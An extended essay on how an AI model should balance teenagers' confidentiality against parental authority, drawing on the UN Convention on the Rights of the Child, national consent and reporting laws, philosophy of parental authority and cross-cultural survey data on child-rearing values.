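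Many states joined the treaty with reservations, which exclude or limit its effect for the state making them. Saudi Arabia's covers every article that conflicts with Islamic law. The United Arab Emirates accepted Article 14, on freedom of thought, conscience and religion, only so far as it agrees with Islamic law. The Holy See said it would read the articles on education, religion, association and privacy so as to protect the "primary and inalienable rights of parents". Poland and Singapore declared that children should exercise several of their rights, including privacy and religion, with respect for parental authority and in line with national customs.

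The Convention forbids reservations that defeat its purpose, and several European governments objected to the broadest ones. The states that made them remained parties anyway, and some have since withdrawn or narrowed them. Indonesia withdrew its reservation in 2005, and Qatar narrowed a general reservation in 2009 but kept the part about Article 14.

These reservations matter most for the religion case because they often concern the articles that would help the 16-year-old. The committee's *General comment No. 20* (2016), on adolescents, urges states to withdraw any reservation to Article 14 and maintains that the child, not the parent, exercises the right to religious freedom. Leaving Islam is a crime in some of the states with reservations, so an assistant there has to consider what the authorities might do to the teenager as well as what the parents might do.

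The United States signed the Convention in 1995, but no president has sent it to the Senate for approval, so American courts don't apply it as binding law. Opponents have argued that it would let international officials second-guess parents and would intrude on matters that belong to the states. It also forbids the death penalty for crimes committed before 18, which some American states allowed until the Supreme Court banned it in 2005. A Texan parent who objected to an assistant's default would not be persuaded by its basis in a treaty that the United States hasn't joined.

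### What the committee says about counselling and monitoring

The committee has 18 independent experts elected by the member states. It reviews each state's record and publishes "general comments" on what the articles require. These comments are far more specific than the treaty.

General comment No. 20, which covers people from 10 to 18, says that all adolescents have a right to confidential medical counselling and advice without a parent's consent. For treatment itself, the committee recommends that states set minimum ages of consent but also accept consent from younger children who show enough understanding. It asks states to consider presuming that adolescents are competent to seek preventive or urgent sexual health care, and it opposes requiring anyone else's consent for contraception. If these standards applied to an assistant, it could encourage the 15-year-old to talk to a parent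 but could not require this before answering.

The standards give less guidance on the 14-year-old who self-harms. The comment recommends mental health care that involves parents, other relatives, friends and schools. The committee's *CRC General Comment No. 4*, from 2003, lets health workers disclose an adolescent's medical information only with the adolescent's consent or in situations that would justify breaching an adult's confidentiality. Serious danger usually qualifies, but neither comment specifies that the person told should be a parent.

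The committee addressed digital technology in *General comment No. 25* (2021), after a consultation with 709 children in 28 countries. The comment says parents' monitoring of a child's digital activity should be proportionate and fit the child's evolving capacities, because careless monitoring may stop a child from contacting a helpline or looking up a sensitive subject. It adds that privacy may be vital when the parents themselves are a threat or are fighting over the child's care.

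The committee gives companies and schools stricter advice. It says digital surveillance of children should not be routine, indiscriminate or secret, and that anyone who uses it should consider the least intrusive means. It also says standards for educational technology should prevent harms such as recording a child's activity and passing it to parents without the child's knowledge or consent. A homework assistant that secretly sent parents every conversation would do this. Alerting parents only in emergencies, and letting the child see the alert, would be much easier to defend.

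The comment is less clear about a parent who asks to see a stored conversation. One paragraph tells states to ensure that children "and their parents or caregivers" can easily access stored data, subject to reasonable limits. A mother could cite it to request the transcript, and her daughter could cite the paragraph on proportionate monitoring to refuse. The principle of evolving capacities suggests that the mother's case is stronger if the daughter is 8 than if she is 16, but it sets no age at which the daughter's case becomes the stronger one.

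The committee also wants online counselling services exempt from any rule that a child must first get parental consent. Elsewhere in the comment, it says that professionals or people with suitable training should provide online health and counselling services, under regulated oversight. A general-purpose chatbot doesn't meet either condition just because many teenagers use it for advice, so that use alone wouldn't entitle its developer to the exemption.

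### How binding are the general comments?

The treaty binds the states that joined it. It also lets the committee make "suggestions and general recommendations", and the general comments developed from that power. The comments are influential interpretations of the law, but states don't vote to accept them and courts don't have to follow them.

General comment No. 25 says that businesses should respect children's rights, but most of its recommendations are about what states should require of businesses. A company's legal duties therefore still depend on whether its country has passed such requirements into law. Campaigners sometimes claim more than this. In a joint letter to governments, the 5Rights Foundation (2026), a children's rights charity, and its co-signatories say the comment is unambiguous that responsibility lies squarely with technology companies. NetFamilyNews quotes Doughty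 Street Chambers, a group of British barristers, as predicting that governments would now recognise the comment as an "explicit obligation".

The International Court of Justice takes comments of this kind seriously but does not always follow them. In 2010 it said it should give "great weight" to the views of the UN's Human Rights Committee, which monitors a different treaty. In 2021 it considered the views of the committee on racial discrimination but reached a different conclusion. A developer should probably treat the children's committee the same way, paying attention to its reasons but remaining free to reject its conclusions for better ones.

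Children also have few ways to enforce the Convention internationally. An optional procedure lets them complain to the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child after trying their own country's courts. The committee reported to the General Assembly that only 51 states had accepted the procedure by February 2024. India, China and Japan had not accepted it.

### Respect for elders in the African Charter

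Most African states have also joined the African Charter on the Rights and Welfare of the Child, which the Organisation of African Unity adopted in 1990. It protects many of the same rights as the UN Convention but differs on parental supervision and children's responsibilities. Article 10 protects a child's privacy but also gives parents a right of "reasonable supervision" over their children's conduct, which the UN Convention's privacy article does not. Article 31 gives children responsibilities, subject to their age and ability. They should help to hold the family together, always show respect to their parents, their elders and others in authority, and assist them when they need it.

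In its *General Comment on Article 31 of the African Charter* (2017), ACERWC, the committee of experts that monitors the Charter, says that the article creates no "overarching duty of obedience". Children face no legal penalty for breaking the responsibilities it lists, and they don't have to fulfil them before they can enjoy their rights. Adults may not use respect as a reason to silence a child. On this interpretation, Article 31 doesn't count against an assistant that keeps a teenager's secrets, even when a 16-year-old in Lagos who reads about leaving the family's religion might seem to be endangering the family's cohesion.

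The committee still takes the responsibilities seriously. It describes African childhood as a time when children gradually take on duties towards the household as well as gaining freedom. Under the Charter, young people have a responsibility to uphold African values through tolerance, dialogue and consultation. The academic article *A dutiful child* concludes that this provision is a valuable addition to human rights law. An assistant could follow this approach by answering the 16-year-old's questions and asking how the news would affect the family, or how to disagree with a grandfather respectfully. It would not have to report the conversation to do either.

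### The contraception case in South Africa

South African law combines a fixed age with an individual assessment. Under section 129 of the *Children's Act, 2005*, children over 12 can consent to medical treatment if they are mature enough to understand its benefits, risks and social implications. For an operation, they also need a parent's or guardian's assistance. The previous statute set the age for treatment at 14 and did not require an assessment of maturity.

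The contraception rule in section 134 of the *Children's Act* is easier to satisfy, because it has no maturity requirement. Condoms don't require the medical advice and examination that other methods do, and no shop may refuse to sell them to a child over 12. Abortion has no minimum age. Providers must advise a minor to consult her parents, family or friends, but they may not turn her away if she chooses not to.

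The main threat to a teenager's secrecy is the criminal law, which requires anyone who knows of a sexual offence against a child to report it to the police. McQuoid-Mason, in *Some consent and confidentiality issues*, warned that this duty might undermine a girl's right to confidentiality when she seeks an abortion. The duty used to cover even consensual sex between two 15-year-olds, because that was an offence. The Constitutional Court held in 2013 that criminalising it violated the children's rights, and Parliament changed the law in 2015. Sex with a consenting 15-year-old is now lawful if the partner is between 12 and 15, or is 16 or 17 and no more than two years older.

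So an assistant can tell the 15-year-old in Durban that a clinic may provide contraception without her parents' consent and must normally keep it confidential. It should add that staff may have to go to the police if her partner is 18 or older. It can give every user this warning without asking the partner's age, which would be intrusive.

### The contraception case in India

India's POCSO Act makes sex with anyone under 18 an offence, with no exception for partners of similar age. If the girl is 15, an adult partner faces at least 20 years in prison. A partner who is also under 18 would go through the juvenile justice system. An adult who knows of an offence and fails to report it, such as a nurse, risks up to six months in prison, a fine or both. The Act exempts children from this penalty.

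In a 2022 abortion case, the Supreme Court softened the duty slightly by holding that a doctor who reports a minor's pregnancy may withhold her identity if she and her guardian ask. The exception is little use to a girl who is hiding the pregnancy from her guardian, and Indian law requires the guardian's written consent to the abortion anyway.

Yet the Indian government also runs a health programme for people aged 10 to 19, with clinics that offer advice on contraception. Officials invite teenagers to discuss sex with staff who may have to report them under criminal law. Two parts of the same government are in conflict here, so a developer told to "follow Indian norms" would not know which part to follow.

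General comment No. 20 asks states not to criminalise consensual, non-exploitative sex between adolescents of similar ages. India did not opt out of the relevant parts of the treaty when it joined in 1992, since its one declaration concerned social and economic rights, especially the rules on child labour. The government could reply that the Convention also requires states to protect everyone under 18 from sexual exploitation, and that police find it easier to enforce a clear age limit than to judge whether a girl freely agreed. That argument is reasonable when the partner is 30 but much weaker when the partner is 16.

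An assistant answering the 15-year-old in Mumbai can explain the methods, mention that shops sell condoms without a consultation, and warn her that clinic staff may have to report. But if an older man is pressuring her, a report to the police might protect her, and a message that presents reporting only as a danger could keep her from getting help. The assistant should also tell her what she can do if anyone is forcing or frightening her, and mention the national child helpline, 1098.

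### Privacy in China and access in Japan

China's Civil Code gives children from 8 to 17 limited legal capacity. They can do things suited to their age and intelligence, but a guardian must agree to most major legal acts. Hospitals generally ask a guardian to sign for a minor's treatment. A developer might guess from this that Chinese law also favours full parental access to a child's messages.

The Law on the Protection of Minors, which the legislature revised in 2020, does nearly the opposite. Article 63 forbids any person or organisation from reading a minor's letters, diaries, emails or other online communications. Parents may do so for a child without legal capacity, which normally means one under 8. The article also makes exceptions for criminal investigations, national security and emergencies that threaten the minor's safety. The same law requires parents to guide and supervise their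 children's internet use, so parents are meant to set limits without reading the messages. Courts may yet have to decide whether a conversation with a machine counts as a communication. A child is also unlikely to sue the parents she lives with, so the rule may be weakly enforced at home.

Japan has no statute setting an age of consent to medical treatment, and its hospitals commonly ask parents to consent for patients under 18. In 2022 the legislature amended the Civil Code to require parents to respect a child's personality and consider the child's age and stage of development. This requirement is close to the principle of evolving capacities in Article 5, though Article 5 addresses states rather than parents.

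In 2023, Japan began a pilot scheme in which pharmacies sold the morning-after pill without a prescription. Girls under 16 couldn't buy it, and a parent had to be involved if the buyer was 16 or 17. When the government approved general sales in October 2025, it dropped the age limit and the parental requirement, though the buyer must take the pill in front of a pharmacist. An assistant that relied on the pilot's rules would wrongly tell the 15-year-old that she couldn't buy it.

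### Who consents for a 15-year-old in Europe

European countries give 15-year-olds very different powers over ordinary medical treatment, even though all of these countries have joined the Convention and most have broadly similar health systems.

| Country | Whose agreement a doctor normally needs |
|---|---|
| Austria | The patient's; the law presumes the ability to decide from 14, but serious treatment also needs a parent |
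| Denmark | The patient's, though the doctor must also inform and involve the parents |
| France | A parent's, with exceptions that include contraception |
| Germany | Depends on the patient's maturity, with no fixed age |
| Netherlands | The patient's and the parents', with exceptions; from 16, the patient's alone |
| Poland | A parent's; from 16, both the patient's and a parent's |

A Danish 15-year-old can accept treatment that her parents oppose, but she can't normally keep it from them. In France, a minor can keep treatment from her parents if it is necessary to protect her health. The doctor must first try to persuade her to consult them. If she still refuses, the doctor can go ahead, provided she brings an adult of her choice, who need not be a relative. Of these laws, France's comes closest to requiring the "trusted adult" that many chatbot replies mention.

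Polish law is harder to explain to a teenager. She can legally consent to sex at 15, but a doctor still needs a parent's agreement to treat her at that age. Legislators set the age limits on sex and medical treatment for different purposes, and no general principle about growing up links the two.

### Does the Convention supply a worldwide standard?

The parties to the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child include Iran, Sweden, China and the Holy See. No other text on parents and children has nearly as much support. Following the convention would at least give a developer grounds to deny that it was imposing Californian values on other countries.

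The treaty also rules out some positions. Giving parents the same veto on every subject for a 7-year-old and a 17-year-old would fail to account for the child's evolving capacities, as would reading all of a teenager's messages for no particular reason. Treating parents as irrelevant would conflict with Articles 5 and 18. Under any plausible reading, an assistant should involve parents less as users grow older.

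But the Convention does not specify where that process should start or how fast it should go. Austria and Poland have nearly opposite rules for a 15-year-old, and both comply with Article 5 as they understand it. Governments could agree on the wording partly because each expected to apply it in its own way, and those that feared they could not made reservations. The general comments settle many of the details, including confidential advice on contraception, but 18 experts wrote them and the 196 parties never agreed to them. A developer therefore can't cite near-universal ratification as authority for a rule that appears only in a comment.

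A defender of the committee could answer that someone has to interpret vague words, and that experts who hear from governments and children everywhere are better placed to do so than an AI company. This is a good reason to give the comments more weight than the company's own intuitions, but the comments still aren't evidence of what families or governments around the world accept.

The contraception case also shows a limit that would remain even if every state endorsed the comments. An assistant could rely on the committee's view to decide whether to answer the 15-year-old in Mumbai without involving her parents, but not to tell her what will happen at the clinic. The nurse there has to follow Indian law, even though the committee says the girl should have confidential advice without anyone else's consent.

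## Why parents have authority, and whether it binds an outsider

Courts and treaty bodies mostly assume that parents have authority over their children and argue about how far it extends. Philosophers have asked why parents have it. Their answers matter most in the religion case, where no illness or clinic gives an outsider a separate reason to help the teenager or to tell the parents. They also bear on what duty a stranger has if a 16-year-old has a duty to obey their parents, which the law rarely addresses directly.

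### Authority for the child's sake

John Locke gave the classic answer in *Of Paternal Power*, a chapter of his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), where he argued that parents' power comes from their duty to care for their children and lasts while the child cannot yet reason. He compared this power to swaddling clothes, which age and reason loosen until they drop off. Locke was arguing against Sir Robert Filmer, who had defended absolute monarchy by tracing the power of kings back to Adam's power as a father. Locke replied that a father's power is limited and that the mother has an equal share in it. He also denied that parents own their children through having made them, because he believed that God made them and holds parents responsible for their care.

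Later in the chapter, Locke concludes that parents who abandon a child lose their power over it, and that a foster father who takes the child in acquires it. He also says parents can hand part of their authority to a tutor or to the master of an apprentice. He calls the power to govern a child "rather the privilege of children, and duty of parents". In his view, grown children still owe their parents honour and gratitude, but not obedience.

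This account doesn't explain why parents should meet a child's need for care if others would do it better. Nor is it obvious that a child's poor judgement justifies giving the child orders. Howard Cohen, who argued in *Equal Rights for Children* (1980) for treating children much more like adults, pointed out that adults hire lawyers and financial advisers for decisions they would make badly, but those advisers can't force them to take the advice. Cohen thought children should have advisers on the same terms.

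### The value of a close relationship

Ferdinand Schoeman tried to explain in 1980 why a child's parents, rather than other adults, should be in charge. He argued that parents have an interest in an intimate relationship with their child, and that intimacy needs privacy and freedom from outside control. Pillote (1982), in *Response to "Rights of Children, Rights of Parents"*, restates the conclusion that such relationships do best without coercive state intervention. But friends and lovers are also intimate, and neither has authority over the other, so Swift, in *Parents' Rights, Children's Religion*, rejects a general appeal to intimacy as a reason for letting one person control another.

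Swift and Harry Brighouse developed a different version in their book *Family Values* (2014). A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes it as a "dual interest" account because it gives both children and adults a stake in the family. Children need a few adults who both love them and have authority over them. They learn self-control and empathy by identifying with people they love, which is hard to do if officials take turns raising them. Adults can find a distinctive kind of fulfilment in being responsible for someone who depends on them so completely. Swift asks the reader to imagine robots that raise children slightly better than parents do. Many people would still oppose a ban on parenting, and he thinks they would be reasonable.

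As parents, people then have only the rights that this relationship requires. Swift applies this rule to religion. Parents must be free to say grace, keep a religious diet at home and take a child to worship, because a parent who hid their deepest commitments would be a stranger to the child. They may hope the child will come to share their faith, but they exceed their authority if they deliberately steer the child towards it, even if the child remains able to judge for themselves. Atheist parents who steer a child away from religion make the same mistake.

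In *Why the Family?*, Ferracioli (2015) objects that the interests Brighouse and Swift identify don't account for different stages of life or cultural settings. The objection is persuasive for teenagers. A toddler clearly needs a loving authority, but a 16-year-old has already formed the attachment and needs more freedom within it. Brighouse and Swift also concede in *Family Values Reconsidered* that their views on parents' right to shape a child's values were not entirely clear.

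Some parents reject the theory's basic premises. A mother who believes that her son will be damned unless he shares her faith may be unable to love him without steering him toward it. Swift admits that whatever she does, something of moral value is lost. He would excuse her for steering her son, but he still thinks she wrongs him. She will reply that truth matters more than making up one's own mind, and Swift accepts that argument cannot resolve this disagreement. Confucian and communal views that treat the family, more than the individual, as the basic unit also start from different premises.

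### A will that is not yet the child's own

In *Childhood and Personhood*, Schapiro (2003) offers an answer to Cohen's point about advisers. A father lets his two-year-old daughter choose her pyjamas but overrules her if she picks thin ones on a freezing night. He wouldn't be entitled to overrule his wife, however badly she chose, so poor judgement can't be what entitles him to overrule his daughter.

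Schapiro's explanation is that the daughter can't yet make choices, good or bad, that are fully her own. Schapiro compares her to a friend who, while severely depressed, decides to quit a job she normally enjoys. Stopping the friend may be justified because she is no longer herself and the decision, in a sense, came from her illness. Following Kant, Schapiro thinks a child is "not yet herself" because instinct still has a strong hold on her, and she has yet to build up a settled standpoint from which to accept or reject her impulses.

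The theory also requires adults to govern children better than instinct would, by protecting their interests and helping them learn to govern themselves. As far as possible, adults should justify restrictions by principles that a free person could later adopt, rather than by "because I said so."

Authority based on a child's condition is harder to justify over older children. Schroeder (2020), in *Treating like a child*, notes that Schapiro earlier described adolescents as people "in search of themselves". The same is true of many people in their twenties and some in their forties, yet strangers may not overrule them for their own good. Schroeder also argues that if authority rests on the child's condition, it is hard to see why parents have more of it than anyone else. Schapiro treats the authority of adults in general as the question to settle first, and leaves for later how it is distributed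 among particular adults.

Schroeder starts instead from the parent's relationship with the child. Parents expect to influence their child for many years and have committed themselves to doing so, so they can push the child towards something that will become the child's own. When his seven-year-old daughter wanted to write a book, he bribed her with a later bedtime to keep at it, until she was the one nagging him. On this view, paternalism is wrong when someone acts like your parent without having that kind of relationship with you.

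Schroeder concedes that a parent who pushes a child is making a bet, and some fathers who push their children in golf lose it. Parents who win can also pose a problem for the theory. If they raise a daughter to welcome a subordinate place, her later choices may count as her own, so the theory gives no grounds for saying her parents violated her autonomy. Schroeder agrees that such parents do wrong, but has to explain why on other grounds.

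### Three limits on what parents may do

Joel Feinberg's limit protects the adult the child will become. A small child can't yet use some rights, which Feinberg calls rights-in-trust, but they can be violated in advance. Millum's *Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future* quotes his description of them as rights "to be saved for the child until he is an adult". For instance, parents who keep a daughter from learning to read cut her off from careers and ideas before she is old enough to miss them.

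No upbringing can keep every future open, though. A child raised among the Amish learns a way of life that few outsiders could enter later, while a child raised in Chicago gains many options but probably loses that one. Someone has to judge which options matter, and devout parents will judge differently from Feinberg. His principle is much more convincing as a ban on closing off most of a child's future than as a demand to maximise the number of choices.

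A child's right to an open future concerns the choices she will have as an adult, so it is less useful for deciding what a teenager may choose now. In *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future*, Bandman (2001) discusses the Amish schooling case, *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, from the position of a 15-year-old who has no right to decide on her education. She had a complaint at 15 regardless of what options she would still have at 25.

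Matthew Clayton would restrict religious upbringing much more. Many liberals hold that a government should not promote a religion, because citizens live under the government's power without having chosen to. In *Anti-Perfectionist Childrearing*, Clayton (2013) argues that children live under their parents' power in the same way, so parents should not enrol a child in a "comprehensive" doctrine, such as a religion, atheism or a controversial view of sexuality.

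One objection is that a four-year-old at prayer has no considered convictions for the parents to override. Clayton answers that the child may grow up to reject having been enrolled in a religion. Parents can't predict this, and they have other good ways to raise a child, so they have a strong reason not to take the risk. But an adult might equally regret having grown up without a faith and its language, festivals and community, and Clayton would have to show that this regret counts for less. Swift's account of intimacy raises another problem, because parents can hardly share their own lives with a child while keeping religion out of the child's life. Swift's narrower ban on deliberate steering is easier to follow, but it would still rule out much of what religious and atheist families ordinarily do.

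The American paediatrician and bioethicist Douglas Diekema asked when the state may override parents who refuse medical treatment for their child. In *Parental Refusals of Medical Treatment* (2004), he argued that the refusal must put the child at significant risk of serious harm, and that it is not enough for another choice to be somewhat better for the child. The danger must also be imminent, and the treatment must be necessary, of proven benefit and clearly worth its risks. The state may not intervene if there is a less intrusive option that the parents would find more acceptable. It should also be willing to intervene in all similar cases, and most parents should be able to agree that intervening was reasonable.

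This harm threshold leaves parents room to make ordinary mistakes. Critics, including the bioethicist Giles Birchley, object that "serious harm" is no more definite than the "best interests" it was meant to replace. For example, the mother who fears damnation believes losing the faith is the worst harm her son could suffer, while a secular judge would not count it as harm at all. Diekema's last two tests help with such disagreements because a rule that most parents could accept can't rest on one family's theology.

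The threshold also concerns the use of force, specifically when a hospital may ask a court to allow treatment of a child against the parents' wishes. Someone who answers a teenager's question isn't forcing anything on the family, so they don't necessarily have to show first that silence would cause serious harm.

### Must an outsider defer to parents?

A parent who accepts any of these justifications could build an argument against an assistant that keeps a teenager's confidence:

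1. Parents have legitimate authority over their child.
2. Outsiders should not undermine legitimate authority.
3. Helping a minor keep a secret from parents undermines it.
4. An AI assistant should therefore defer to the parents.

Almost everyone accepts that parents have some authority over their children. Humanum Review's *The Pre-Political Origins of Parental Rights* defends a strong form of this claim, that parents' authority is original and does not come from the state, whose own authority over children is secondary. If so, an AI company has no better standing than a government to take the parents' place. But where an authority comes from doesn't determine how far it extends. Locke also thought that parents' power did not depend on government, yet he held that it ended when the child could reason. The argument therefore works only if parents have authority over the particular thing the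 minor is doing, which is easy to establish for a nine-year-old's bedtime and much harder for a 16-year-old's beliefs about God.

Parental authority can also lapse. Noggle explains in *Special Agents* that if parents are like trustees acting for the child, they are free to use their own judgement only if they carry out their duties. An assistant hears only the teenager's account and usually can't tell whether the parents are doing so. It should presume that they are until something in the conversation suggests otherwise. Strictness and religious conviction are not evidence of neglect.

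The claim that outsiders should not undermine parents' authority is plausible if it means they shouldn't obstruct it, but much less plausible if it means they must help enforce it. For example, a father who bans sweets can fairly ask his neighbours not to slip any to his son, but he can't expect the corner shop to ring him whenever the boy buys some.

Swift would go further. He thinks some loss of parental influence is healthy, and that schools should correct for the influence of the home by showing children other ways to live. Dailey and Rosenbury make a similar argument in *The New Law of the Child*. They criticise American law for concentrating on which adults control a child, and want it to also protect children's present interests, including relationships with other adults, exposure to new ideas and privacy. A parent can reject both proposals and still agree that a shopkeeper has no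 duty to inform on customers.

### Silence, information, secrecy and deception

The claim about secrets covers four acts that affect parents very differently:

- Declining to report: the outsider does not tell the parents what the minor said.
- Answering a question: the outsider gives the minor accurate information.
- Urging secrecy: the outsider advises the minor not to tell the parents.
- Helping to deceive: the outsider helps to give the parents a false belief, for example by inventing a study group to explain an absence.

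An outsider has a duty to tell parents what their child has said only if there is a special reason, such as grave danger or a prior agreement with the parents. Staying silent takes no power away from the parents, who can still ask their child, set rules and explain their own views. Sue Axon argued in the English courts that parents can't guide a child through something they know nothing about, and that is a real loss. But if it were enough to create a duty to report, every friend, cousin and bus driver who overheard a teenager would have the same duty.

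Answering a child's question can interfere with a parent's rule, particularly if the parent has forbidden the subject. The child's age matters, and so does whether the outsider knows about the rule. Parents of a seven-year-old have good reason to decide when the child will read about massacres, and an adult who knowingly goes behind their backs undermines them. For a 16-year-old, information mostly helps build the judgment that parents are supposed to be developing. If Schapiro is right that adults must help children learn to govern themselves, a parent who is doing this well has little reason to worry about an accurate answer.

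Urging secrecy is more serious, because the outsider is then trying to weaken the teenager's relationship with their parents. A teenager who hears "your parents wouldn't understand" may stop confiding in them about other things too. Even if the parents had no authority over the subject, this advice would be wrong, because an outsider rarely knows enough about the family to give it. Warning a teenager to consider their safety before telling a violent father is different because it responds to a particular danger, and a careful outsider would also suggest someone else to tell.

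Helping a child deceive their parents wrongs the parents directly because, on Schapiro's account of deception between adults, a person who doesn't know what is really going on can't accept or refuse it. Parents are owed honesty as adults, apart from any authority they have over their child. The lie may also put the child at risk if something goes wrong and nobody knows where to look. A lie to help a child escape abuse could still be justified, as lies to dangerous people sometimes are.

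The argument therefore supports a duty not to turn a minor against their parents or help deceive the parents. It doesn't support a general duty to report conversations or refuse answers.

### A librarian, an aunt, a doctor and a teacher

Not everyone a teenager might ask is equally free to perform the four acts. A librarian has no special relationship with a 16-year-old boy who borrows a book about leaving a religion. She can find the book, recommend a better one and say nothing to his family. The American Library Association holds that parents may restrict their own children's use of a library, but librarians should not do it for them. She would exceed her role, though, if she followed the boy to his table to tell him that his parents were wrong.

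An aunt can do more. She has known him since birth and will still know him at 40, so on Schroeder's account she has some authority that doesn't come from his parents. She can press him to think again, or to wait until after his exams. But she also owes something to her sister, who may ask her outright what is going on. If she refuses to say, she will probably reveal a good deal, and if she lies, she will damage two relationships.

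Doctors may keep secrets because their profession's rules allow it, and the justification is largely patients' health. That permission gives them no special standing in a family's dispute about God. Teachers are the most mixed case, because Locke would say that parents have delegated some authority to them, which suggests loyalty to the parents, whereas Swift wants schools to widen a child's view beyond the home. On either view, a teacher may explain what other people believe but may not campaign to convert the class.

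An assistant that answers a factual question is most like the librarian, because it has no history with the family and normally no authority from the parents. The comparison weakens as conversations grow longer, since a chatbot that a teenager talks to every night may influence them as much as an aunt does. But in Schroeder's theory, authority requires commitment as well as influence. An aunt will have to live with the results of her advice, while a company may withdraw the product next year. Greater influence therefore gives the assistant more reason for restraint but doesn't give it the right to act as a parent.

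Parents could delegate some of their authority to an AI assistant, as Locke thought they could to a tutor. If a family sets up an assistant for a nine-year-old and limits the subjects it can discuss, the assistant should normally keep to those limits. But parents can't delegate authority they lack, so delegation does less to justify secret surveillance of a 17-year-old's religious reading.

### The religion case

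When a 16-year-old who doubts the family's religion wants to read about leaving it, the parents' claim to control that information is weak. Locke might side with the parents for a few more years, since he noted that the English law of his day presumed people able to govern themselves at 21, and in some cases sooner. Swift, Clayton and Feinberg would not side with them. If the teenager is physically safe, Diekema's threshold gives no reason for alarm either way. The assistant should answer and need not tell the parents.

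The assistant should also let the teenager decide whether to leave the religion. Swift points out that nobody thinks we may raise other people's children in our own religion, and the same objection applies to arguing them out of one. An assistant that pressed the case for leaving would be doing what Swift says even parents may not do, without the love and long responsibility that might excuse a parent. It can describe why people leave, why others stay or return, and how believers answer the doubts the teenager has raised.

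Suppose instead that the parents are committed atheists and their 16-year-old wants to read about becoming a Catholic. Anyone who would help the first teenager but alert the second one's parents is taking a side on religion, whatever they say about authority.

The parents still lose something if they never hear about the doubts, because they can't answer questions their child takes elsewhere. An assistant can reduce this loss by suggesting a question the teenager could ask them, or ask a cleric the teenager trusts. Swift gives a reason to do so that doesn't depend on obedience: a family is more likely to survive a break over religion if parent and child understand each other's views. The assistant should also ask what would happen at home if the teenager raised their doubts, since a teenager who might lose their home needs a safe place to stay before having that conversation.

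The teenager may then ask for help hiding the change. The assistant can explain that they can decline to discuss their beliefs and still respect the parents, but not if it writes a false account of last Sunday's sermon to make it seem that the teenager attended. The request is harder to handle if the teenager expects violence should the parents notice the absence. The assistant then has to weigh a lie against a possible assault, with only the teenager's account of the family, and should put most of its effort into finding a nearby adult who can protect the teenager.

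## How families differ across cultures, and whose values models express

The case for answering the 16-year-old's questions about leaving a religion rests mostly on liberal premises, which many families reject. A developer might prefer to follow the family norms of each user's country. To do that, it would need to know what those norms are and how many families there hold them.

### What adults want children to learn

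The World Values Survey has asked adults around the world about their beliefs since 1981. One question lists eleven qualities that children can learn at home and asks people to choose up to five that they consider especially important. King's College London's *Parenting priorities* (2023) compares answers that this survey and its European counterpart collected in 24 countries between 2017 and 2022. These are the shares of adults in nine of those countries who chose three of the qualities:

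| Country | Obedience | Independence | Religious faith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 58% | 31% | 73% |
| Mexico | 57% | 33% | 32% |
| Egypt | 56% | 14% | 82% |
| Spain | 41% | 47% | 15% |
| Indonesia | 32% | 54% | 75% |
| United States | 21% | 56% | 32% |
| United Kingdom | 12% | 53% | 9% |
| China | 6% | 79% | 1% |
| Japan | 3% | 60% | 4% |

Chinese adults chose obedience less often than British adults did, and independence much more often. Spaniards chose obedience about twice as often as Americans did. These figures don't fit the usual contrast between an independent West and an obedient East.

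Opinion can also change within a generation. In Great Britain, 50% of adults chose obedience in 1998 and 11% in 2022. In the United States, the share fell from 39% in 1990 to 21% in 2017.

The question is too imprecise to give an AI developer much guidance. It refers to "children" in general, so one person may picture a 5-year-old and another a 15-year-old. Someone who leaves out obedience may value it but think five other qualities matter more. The question also doesn't cover secrets, and a father who values obedience may still consider his daughter's diary private. The King's comparison also leaves out India and South Africa, where the contraception case is especially difficult or especially clear.

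### When teenagers expect to decide for themselves

Developmental psychologists have asked teenagers more directly at what age they expect to be free to do various things, such as choose their own friends or go out at night. Feldman and Rosenthal found in 1991 that teenagers in Hong Kong expected these freedoms later than teenagers in Australia and the United States.

In a 1998 study, Andrew Fuligni surveyed about a thousand American adolescents with Mexican, Chinese, Filipino and European backgrounds. The groups held different beliefs about parents' authority and when independence should begin, but reported similar levels of conflict and closeness with their parents. An assistant would therefore be wrong to treat a later age of independence as a sign of an unhappy home.

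Expectations also depend on how parents behave. *Parenting Styles and Parent–Adolescent Relationships* found that teenagers expected the least additional autonomy if their parents were "authoritative", meaning they set rules but respected the child's views. Teenagers with authoritarian, indulgent or neglectful parents expected more, and had more conflict at home. The researchers suggest that the first group already had about as much freedom as they wanted.

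A single age of independence would be misleading, because teenagers claim control over some matters long before others. Judith Smetana and Charles Helwig have applied social domain theory to family life. It distinguishes moral matters, which concern harm or unfairness to other people, from conventional ones, which concern a group's rules, such as table manners, and personal ones, such as friendships and hobbies, which mainly affect the teenager. Smetana treats risks to the teenager's own health and safety as a further type.

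In 2006, Smetana and colleagues asked 276 teenagers and 249 of their parents, from ethnically diverse, lower middle-class American families, what teenagers ought to tell their parents. Both groups thought the obligation was strongest for safety and weakest for personal matters, but the parents thought their teenagers had a greater duty to tell them things than the teenagers themselves did.

These distinctions separate the three cases better than age does. Self-harm is a safety issue, and even teenagers accept that parents have some claim to know about it. Contraception is partly a personal issue and partly a health one. The 16-year-old will probably regard religious doubt as personal, while the parents may see it as a moral issue or a duty to the community. A survey can't settle their disagreement about what type of question it is.

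Research in China suggests that young people outside the West also recognize a personal domain. Helwig and colleagues (2003) asked Chinese adolescents how families, schools and groups of friends should make various decisions. Their answers depended on the decision, and they did not leave everything to adults. *Moral Judgment Among Chinese Urban and Rural Students* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies showing that children in many cultures distinguish moral, social and personal matters from an early age, though cultures differ on what counts as personal. The paper's own survey of 605 students found that ninth-graders tended to defend the personal domain when it conflicted with moral demands. But the survey questions were about hitting, keeping dropped money and refusing to help, so the results are only indirect evidence about what teenagers may keep from parents.

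### How much a country reveals about a family

An assistant that knows only that a user lives in Nigeria might guess that the user's parents consider obedience especially important. If parents there answer as other adults do, that guess will be wrong for 42% of them. A randomly chosen Nigerian adult and a randomly chosen British adult would agree about 44% of the time on whether obedience is especially important, even though their countries' averages are 46 points apart. The chance that both chose obedience is 0.58 × 0.12, or 7%, and the chance that neither did is 0.42 × 0.88, or 37%.

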